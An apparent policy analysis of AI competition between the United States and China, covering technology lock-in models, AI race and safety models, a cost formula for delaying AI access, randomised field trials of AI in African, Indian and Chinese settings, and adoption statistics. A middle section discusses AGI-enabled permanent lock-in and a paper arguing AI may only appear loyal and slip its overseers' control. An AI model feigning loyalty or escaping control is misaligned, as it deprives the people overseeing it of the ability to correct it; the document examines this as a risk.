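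The basic model also ends with a single winner, whereas people in this debate fear two lasting blocs. Arthur mentions that both technologies can survive if the advantage of having more adopters levels off or if buyers' circumstances differ too much. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. Strong political preferences could have the same effect among countries. A government that valued its preferred stack 100 units above the other would switch only if the other led by more than 200 adopters, which is more countries than there are. Washington, Beijing and some of their allies are presumably in that position. Two blocs would therefore last only if the advantage of having more adopters were strong enough to hold each bloc together but too weak to overcome the preferences that separate them.

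Arthur's advice to governments depends on timing. A modest subsidy can tip the outcome before adoption reaches the threshold for entrenchment. After that, a small subsidy has no effect, and one large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner. This supports the case for exporting American AI quickly. Arthur adds in the 1989 article that expectations can make entrenchment more likely. For example, a ministry that expects its neighbours to buy from Huawei has a reason to do so too.

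But Arthur's model leaves out pricing and strategy. Nobody in it owns the technologies or sells them below cost, whereas cheap Chinese state credit helped to pay for Konza. Buyers in the model also cannot wait or buy from both sides. Arthur wrote in 1983 that no one had yet shown whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy.

### What strengthens the pull and what weakens it

The pull varies across the layers of the AI stack and is strongest for chips and cloud services. When many firms in a region use the same chips, the next buyer can find both engineers who know the chips' software and programs that already run on it. Cloud companies open data centres and add services where they have customers. Trained staff have a similar effect. Microsoft's planned training of Kenyan civil servants, for example, would also have made it easier for other employers in Nairobi to hire people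 who knew Azure. A long cloud contract, by contrast, mainly stops an existing customer from leaving. This helps make it more realistic to assume, as Arthur does, that buyers keep what they chose.

Shortages work against the pull of increasing returns. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Data centres similarly compete for electricity, so a second large one near Nairobi could be harder to run than the first.

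Models are much easier to change. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that many companies already use several at once. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can often replace one model with another by editing a few lines of code. Open-weight models further reduce dependence on a supplier. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while using more AI, partly by making Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers' work.

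The evidence on how freely people move between models is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. American developers had 33%. But people who use OpenRouter have chosen to make switching easy, so they are a poor sample of everyone else. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching costs are substantial, because customers keep paying several times the price of an open model. Some of those customers, though, may be paying for better answers, or for a company they can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

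A ministry can switch AI suppliers in an afternoon and still depend on either the United States or China. If it has downloaded a model, it depends on them only for future versions. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration among the producers of frontier models with an index that runs up to 10,000. The index was only about 490 by developer in 2025, but about 5,539 by nationality in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. Two countries with equal shares and no competitors would score 5,000.

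### How long entrenchment could last

In Arthur's model, people stay with a technology because it is in their interest. A government that stays in power against its people's wishes needs a different explanation, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offer in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not argue that this is likely.

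Institutions usually lose their original aims because founders die and their successors want something else, officials disobey, or later generations read the old rules differently. With AGI, an institution could store a detailed account of its founders' aims, together with AI systems or emulated human minds that understand them. It could keep many copies in different places and use error correction to keep them intact. When something unforeseen came up, it could ask one of these systems what the founders would have wanted, then reset it to its original state so that its values did not drift. AI workers with the same aims would replace human enforcers who might rebel, a prospect Amodei also fears.

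The argument holds only if AI can replace people in all of these jobs and developers can reliably give it the aims they choose. It also requires an institution that no outsider can overthrow, either because the institution dominates the world economically and militarily or because the major powers have agreed to protect it.

The assumption about reliable aims is open to doubt. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI only appears loyal. An AI agent doesn't fear prison and has no family to protect, so a regime cannot discipline it the way it disciplines officials. The regime would also have to deal with many citizens who had lost their jobs to AI. This is a reasonable objection to the view that autocrats will find AI easy to control, but it is little comfort, since AI that a dictator cannot control may be dangerous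 to everyone else too. It does mean that Amodei's worst political outcome and Tegmark's loss of control are alternatives, at least over the long term, because a regime that lost control of its AI would not last for a million years.

The assumption about outsiders matters more for blocs. Two blocs with powerful AI would still threaten each other, so neither would satisfy it unless defence became much easier than attack or they agreed to leave each other alone. A democratic coalition with an overwhelming lead would come much closer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument applies to almost any set of aims, good or bad, so people outside such a coalition have reason to ask what its aims are and who could change them.

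Entrenchment can also be a matter of degree. A government with a constant 2% risk of collapse each year lasts 50 years on average, and one with a 10% risk lasts 10 years. AI surveillance might reduce a regime's yearly risk from 10% to 2% without more exotic technology. To last a million years on average, a regime would have to reduce that risk to one in a million, including the risk from causes nobody has thought of.

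### Races and safety

Shulman also co-wrote an earlier model that people on both sides of the dispute cite, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

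A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill decides the race and that a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each team has chosen the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

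What the teams know about each other turns out to matter a great deal.

- If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams.
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses that skill divided by (e × n − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If everyone's skill is public, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to 1.

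The last rule follows from the runner-up's choices. If the leader's safety level is s and the runner-up is behind by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by being at least Δ less safe than the leader, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ ÷ e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

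The risk of disaster below follows from the model's formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More information usually increases the danger. So do more teams, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are five. Greater enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. With two teams, public information and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42% to 67%.

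Supporters of a democratic lead can cite the rule for public information. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 20%, while one that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. Anthropic similarly warns that a neck-and-neck race would push firms to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that some developers may be more careless than others, a possibility the formal model leaves out. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

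Opponents of racing can cite the same model for its treatment of enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) does so, arguing that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. It also warns that a developer willing to abandon safety might win. This worry is plausible for real races but does not follow from Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium, in which the most skilled team still wins whenever teams know their own skill. The danger in that equilibrium is that competition makes the winner less careful.

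These two readings conflict over chip controls. Suppose that controls increase the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but also increase enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 60% to 50%, despite its larger lead. Supporters of the controls need to show that the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. They cannot use the model to show this, because it treats lead and enmity as independent.

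In ChinAI, Ding quotes the exception about private information to question whether a large American lead would be safer. The passage supports him less than it seems to, because it concerns the number of teams, while Anthropic's claim is about the size of a lead. In the paper, "higher capability" also means that skill counts for more in the race. The exception further requires that each team not know its rivals' skill. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Today anyone can compare released models on public tests. Rhodium Group cites an index built from more than 50 such tests, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. What companies hold back is less visible, so the present situation is somewhere between public and private information.

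Later work makes the finding about information harder to apply. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to go slowly and share the risk of a disaster. A firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, and the longer that takes, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing a rival's strength encourages corner-cutting in an open race, but an agreement to slow down is hard to keep without that knowledge. Amodei's September proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company fits the newer model better.

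*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people playing a simplified race. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. In the 2013 model, a runner-up that is far enough behind gives up, but participants who were behind tended to take risks, which is a problem for a strategy of staying far ahead. Governments may behave differently because they have much more to lose than participants in an experiment. Still, a policy that aims to leave China two years behind should allow for the possibility that China will respond by taking more risks.

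Whether a country should race depends largely on the payoffs a modeller assumes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so a country that pauses alone must lose, and both sides race and neglect safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two states that can race or pause, but it includes the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, along with the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology. If that harm is great enough, pausing can be in a state's own interest. The payoff from racing may also be smaller than governments expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its work, so a big advantage would be hard to achieve. None of these models can be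 used to estimate how likely a disaster is, which the governments and companies in the race disagree about.

### When waiting pays

A simple calculation helps to show when it would be worth making people wait for AI until better rules exist. Suppose that each year of waiting costs b units of benefit, so a delay of d years costs b × d. An entrenched authoritarian bloc would cause a loss of L units a year for T years, or L × T altogether. Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of such a bloc by more than

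(b × d) ÷ (L × T).

Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and L = 2, values invented for illustration. If the bloc would last 50 years, the threshold is 5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. A delay that cut the chance from 20% to 12% would be worthwhile, but a cut to only 17% would not be enough. If the bloc would last only 10 years, the threshold is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percentage points, so the delay would not be worthwhile even if it cut the chance from 20% to zero.

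The result depends heavily on T, the number people know least about. If T is a million years, which *AGI and Lock-in* considers possible, a five-year delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the chance by only one in 400,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, and a delay might just as easily raise the chance by the same amount. Giving less weight to distant losses is one way to limit the problem. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an endless loss counts as much as 50 years of undiscounted loss, which brings the threshold back to about 5%. Many philosophers object to giving people's suffering less weight because they live later, and on their view the very long term still dominates the calculation.

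The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Waiting would mainly hurt people who need the medicines or teaching now, many of them in poor countries, but the US government would probably make the decision. Kenya's government, for example, could accept every number in the formula and still object to the US deciding for people who would bear the harm.

A delay could cover only large data centres. If poor countries got medicines and ordinary access to models immediately, b might be 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold for a 50-year bloc would be 0.5%. Amodei proposes roughly this kind of delay, which is much easier to defend than withholding AI in general. For chips that go only to China, b would mostly measure what Chinese users lose, plus whatever other countries lose from having fewer cheap Chinese products.

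In the model so far, delay lowers the chance of an authoritarian bloc, but it could also raise that chance if countries that cannot get American AI turn to China. Suppose five extra years for making rules would cut the chance by 8 percentage points, but countries moving to the Chinese side would add 10, for a net rise of 2 points. With T = 50, the delay loses 5 units of benefits and adds 2 units of expected harm from the bloc. A shorter delay would only make the loss smaller. If exclusion raises the chance on balance, no delay is worthwhile, however bad the bloc would be, because a worse bloc makes delay more harmful.

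Arthur's model shows how this could happen. If six countries a year choose a stack while the American one is unavailable, the Chinese stack gains 24 adopters in four years, which takes it past the threshold of 20 in the earlier example. After a three-year delay, its lead is 18, still short of the threshold. But if the United States then entered the market and countries kept choosing indefinitely, the Chinese stack would still win more than nine times in ten.

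Some evidence suggests that exclusion pushes countries this way. Rhodium Group says the June cut-off of Anthropic's models made Chinese open-weight models more attractive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how that ecosystem grew as American restrictions tightened. The timing is consistent with the restrictions causing the growth but does not prove it, because China had policies favouring open-source AI before the United States stepped up its chip controls.

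The danger also depends on the layer of technology. A country that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day, but it can switch back almost as easily. Chips are harder to replace, and for now China cannot supply many of them. Rhodium Group expects Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity to compete abroad through 2030, and reports that Huawei's attempts to export small numbers of AI chips to the Gulf and South-East Asia largely failed under American pressure. Delay is therefore least likely to backfire with chips, where entrenchment is strongest, but only until China can export them in quantity. It already does this with mobile network equipment. Since 2018, Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7, which gives China a foothold in hardware that is slow to replace.

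This analysis assumes that countries using Chinese technology would form an authoritarian bloc. Arthur's threshold determines when buyers will choose the same technology, but using the same technology does not commit them to the same politics. Researchers would have to estimate the loss L and the duration T by judgement, since no AI bloc has yet existed long enough to study. The only quantity they can begin to measure now is b, the benefit that people give up by waiting, by giving AI tools to some clinics and schools and comparing them with others.

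## Field trials of AI in poorer countries

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which classes, clinicians or villages get an AI tool. The clearest gains so far have come in schools. In Kenyan clinics, AI improved clinicians' work, but nobody has yet shown that it made patients healthier. A Kenyan trial of AI business advice found no detectable average gain.

### Tutors in the classroom

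In late 2025, Google and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, ran a trial in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, with Gemini in a tutoring mode that mostly asks questions and seldom gives answers. Teachers planned these lessons and led a discussion at the end of each. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

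According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a maths test at the end, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. The interval is wide partly because the researchers randomised only 48 classes, and pupils in the same class share a teacher.

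Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the trial, so Google was helping to pay for a test of its own product. As a safeguard, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. A field worker at each school charged the tablets and fixed technical problems, which an ordinary school would have to do for itself.

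The World Bank ran an earlier trial in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, pupils attended after-school English sessions in which they used Microsoft Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that included digital skills and knowledge of AI, and by 0.23 in English alone. The English result is the better measure because the sessions taught pupils about AI directly, but it still combines the effect of the chatbot with that of extra practice after school. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the number of pupils studied at 759 and also reports a gain of 0.21 standard deviations in their school's regular end-of-term exam.

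*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger gain from a simpler set-up in Ghana. Around 500 pupils took part. Those in the treatment group could spend one hour of study hall a week practising maths on a phone with Rori, a WhatsApp tutor. They gained 0.36 standard deviations. The team called the evaluation preliminary, and one of the researchers worked for Rising Academies, the school network behind Rori.

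Headlines often convert such results into years of schooling, which can mislead. Henkel and colleagues equate 0.36 standard deviations with about one extra year of learning, while Google equates its smaller gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years. The conversion depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year, so where schools teach very little, a modest gain can look like several terms of learning.

Other trials have had weaker results. Contractor and Reyes, two economists at Middlebury College, collected 14 randomised studies that tested students without AI at the end. The studies include trials from Nigeria and Sierra Leone, as well as four from China and one from Turkey, which are much richer countries.

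| Students | What the AI group used | Effect on a test taken without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, secondary-school maths (839 in the whole trial) | GPT-4 with no restrictions | −0.19 |
| The same Turkish trial | GPT-4 instructed not to give direct answers | −0.01 |
| China, secondary-school physics (349 in two experiments) | AI hints and feedback on homework | +0.03 to +0.21, none statistically significant |
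| China, 77 medical interns | Two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT | −0.07, not statistically significant |
| China, 110 medical students | ChatGPT-4 for a week's revision | +0.40 |
| China, 187 dental students | ChatGPT-3.5 alongside training videos | +0.67 |

The Turkish pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did worse than them once everyone had to work unaided. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users lost marks in exams. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well. This fits the findings from Sierra Leone, where pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of their conversations. Teachers there were in the room and had written the opening questions. A ministry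 that gave every pupil a chatbot account without involving teachers in this way could get the Turkish result instead.

### Fewer errors and healthier patients

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. A yellow light comes with optional advice. The officer must read a red warning before continuing, but can reject it.

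In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult, a tool powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o model, to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors graded the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

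The doctors judged these errors from written records. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the doctors found such errors in more than half of the visits without it. They counted missing follow-up plans as errors, as well as unsuitable drugs. Most patients recovered anyway. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

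A better record improves a patient's health only if the advice is right, the clinician acts on it, and the patient follows the treatment. The illness must also be one that would not have cleared up by itself.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on patients directly. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that did not go away. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

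After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures, 102 against 94. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Kawangware clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

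The trial was too small to show whether the AI reduced treatment failures. Preventing a quarter of them would have meant only about 24 fewer cases in the AI group, and chance alone can easily shift the number of failures by a dozen. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Mateen is also the chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial with Gates Foundation money. The results do make a large benefit unlikely. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

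As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool kept better notes. Expert reviewers were also more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the researchers found no difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. One reason may be that clinicians often did not take the tool's advice. Of 1,000 red warnings, the reviewers considered 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed only about 20% in full.

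The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. That comparison leaves out computers, software development and staff training. If the tool prevents even a few treatment failures per 1,000 patients, it could be well worth its price. Penda's clinics are unusually well run, with electronic records since 2017 and regular audits. Agweyu and colleagues think weaker clinics might benefit more. Those clinics would first need electronic records for the AI to read.

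A trial at a large public hospital in China gave AI to patients instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits and offered a random group of patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor. Only 17% used it. Among all patients offered it, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Patients with access also said they were less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice.

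The chatbot warned about medicines far more often than about tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers train models this way to avoid legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary scan. Caution about antibiotics is also medically sound where doctors overprescribe them, so the researchers do not say whether patients ended up better off. Either way, a developer's choices about its model affected what doctors prescribed.

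### Advice for businesses and farms

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023. Four in five owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The final results, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, show no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

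An average can hide such a split. If half of the owners lost 10% and half gained 15%, the average gain would be 2.5%, which is very hard to detect among a few hundred small firms whose takings vary a lot. The gap between stronger and weaker owners is better established than the exact gain or loss of either group. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but carried out different suggestions, so a more accurate model might not have helped the weaker owners much. Universities and philanthropic funds paid for the trial.

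Farmers in India have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, from J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials, describes a study that randomised 250 villages in the state of Telangana in 2022. Researchers gave 497 households in 100 villages a forecast about 40 days ahead. Another 495 households in 100 villages got nothing, and the remaining villages got insurance. The forecast came from a climate institute in Potsdam, Germany, and J-PAL does not describe it as AI.

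The forecast was for an average year. Farmers who had expected early rain got bad news and cultivated 22% less land, while those who had expected late rain got good news and cultivated 21% more. An index of household welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, mostly because people ate better. The profit figures are much less certain, partly because floods hit the area. Excluding flooded farms, farmers who got good news earned perhaps $493 more, and those who got bad news earned $341 less from farming. The farmers who got bad news may still have benefited, because some of them put their effort into other businesses and avoided planting crops that a short season could have ruined.

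AI can make such forecasts quickly and cheaply. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes tests of seven models, including Google's NeuralGCM, on nearly 60 monsoon seasons. The Indian government then sent AI forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. This is far more people than in any of the trials, but scale does not show how much the messages helped. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha, in which some areas got voice calls as well as texts. Since both groups received the texts, the comparison can measure what the calls added but not how much the AI forecast helped.

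The University of Chicago has said that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but the profit figures from Telangana are too imprecise to support such a strong claim. There is better evidence that farmers act on forecasts. The Innovation Commission (2025), hosted by the same university, reports that farmers changed what they did in five out of six randomised trials. Errors can therefore harm farmers. A plant scientist quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* said that a wrong early forecast can kill seedlings and force farmers to sow again.

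### Who gains and how long the gains last

People who were already ahead often gained most. In Sierra Leone, a pupil's gain from Gemini was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation of initial maths skill. On that pattern, a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06 standard deviations, while a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45. Google suspects that poor reading, low motivation and little experience with computers hold weaker pupils back. According to ZME Science, however, the programme in Nigeria helped pupils at all levels, and girls, who had started behind boys, gained more.

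Unequal access creates a further gap before anyone starts using the tool. In the Chinese hospital, younger, male and employed patients were more likely to try the chatbot. Doctors who saw some patients with access did not change how they treated their other patients, so the effects were limited to the patients who used it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a Spanish-language experiment, required participants to have a personal computer, which excluded slightly more of those with less education. Trials also tend to take place where the basic problems are already solved. Penda's patients live in a capital city and can reach a clinic with computers, and many have insurance.

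There is little evidence on how long the gains last. The Sierra Leone and Nigeria trials tested pupils at the end of the programme, and Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for only two weeks. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates a timed assignment, let some of them use AI, and tested everyone again without AI only a week later. The AI group's advantage had shrunk from 0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations. It seemed to last for students who had asked AI for explanations and to disappear for the few who had let it write their essays, but the students chose how to use it.

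For adults at work, AI's effect on habits may matter more than its effect on memory. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which clinicians with AI Consult set off at least one red warning gradually fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes that trigger warnings. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on the tool for years could instead weaken clinicians' skills. In the Chinese hospital, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still having slightly more tests in the months after the trial, but the fall in prescriptions had faded.

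### Whether the gains need frontier models

None of these trials randomly assigned people to stronger or weaker models, which would be the cleanest test of how much model strength matters. Indirect evidence suggests that most of the measured gains do not require today's frontier models. The Kenyan business owners and the Nigerian pupils used GPT-4, and Penda used GPT-4o. The pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were among the strongest models of 2025, but developers have since released much better ones. Open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, are not far behind American models, so they can probably now do what GPT-4 did in these trials.

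Penda's experience shows why a stronger model is not always the better choice. Its staff preferred GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, while models that reason for longer might have responded after the clinician had decided. They built AI Consult so that another model, including a cheaper one, could replace GPT-4o. In the first month, clinicians with the tool ignored red warnings almost as often as those without it would have. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now putting models to use in real clinics, no longer the quality of the models.

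Even simpler software can help. Before it used language models, Penda had a system of fixed rules that reminded clinicians of the national guidelines for common conditions. Adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, but there was no control group and Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the software may not explain the whole rise. The rules also covered few conditions, which is why Penda moved on to AI. In Turkey, the same GPT-4 model did harm as a tutor with no restrictions and almost none when the researchers told it to withhold answers, so how people set up a tutor can matter a great deal.

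Forecasting the monsoon takes specialised weather models, which are much smaller than frontier language models. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates six weather models that are open-source or have public data. A country can use them without access to any American company's best chatbot.

Researchers have started to compare cheaper and open-weight language models with leading ones on local medical questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared answers from local clinicians and five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and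 colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in Kenya with 507 written cases. Such studies can show which models answer well enough, though the Penda trials suggest that good answers may do little for patients.

This means that delaying poor countries' access to only the newest models would sacrifice little of the benefit that researchers have measured so far, while withholding AI altogether would sacrifice all of it. But the trials tested assistants for teachers, clinicians and shopkeepers, so they cannot show what people would lose by waiting for a model that could discover a malaria drug or safely treat patients where there is no clinician. Those benefits are closer to the ones Amodei has in mind.

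### Effects on power between states

A trial measures a tool's effect by comparing two groups that differ only in whether they have the tool. This makes trials unsuitable for measuring power between states. If Penda's use of an American model gave Washington some influence over Kenya, comparing the two groups would not reveal it, because that influence would affect the whole country, including patients whose clinicians did not have AI Consult.

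Researchers would have to randomise countries, giving some an American AI stack, some a Chinese one and some none, and then wait for decades. No government would agree to this, and there are too few countries for a reliable result. Countries also respond to their neighbours' choices, as buyers do in Arthur's model, so those without AI would not be a valid control group.

Trials do provide a little evidence about dependence. Penda could replace its model fairly easily, which would limit the harm if an American company had to cut off access. The Chinese hospital trial shows that a developer's design choices can change what people do after they talk to a chatbot. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a foreign model changes its users' political views. They would still have to work out whether a government could use that influence over individuals to sway another state.

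## Adoption data and economic projections

Usage data show that a much larger share of people still have AI tools in richer countries than in poorer ones. Economists expect AI to raise incomes in both, but most of their projections show larger gains for rich countries unless poorer ones get better infrastructure and use AI more widely.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, loose names for the richer and poorer countries. These are Microsoft's latest figures, as reported in a Chinese technology news article, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

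| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening gap, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. That is true in percentage points, but relative to its starting level, adoption grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period, so the ratio between their adoption rates stayed roughly the same. The South also has far more people, and the figures imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users already live there.

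Internet access explains a good part of the gap. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and 23% of its internet users still used AI, its adoption rate in the first quarter would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half of the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than internet users.

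Individual countries also differ widely from the averages. Thailand reached 13.4% in the second quarter, according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency. South Africa was at 23.1% in the first quarter, IT-Online reported. The United Arab Emirates is above 70%, while the United States ranks 21st, at 33%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. But adoption can rise quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of users in Laos grew by 31%, and 12 of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest were in Asia. Microsoft thinks better performance in local languages was one of the main causes.

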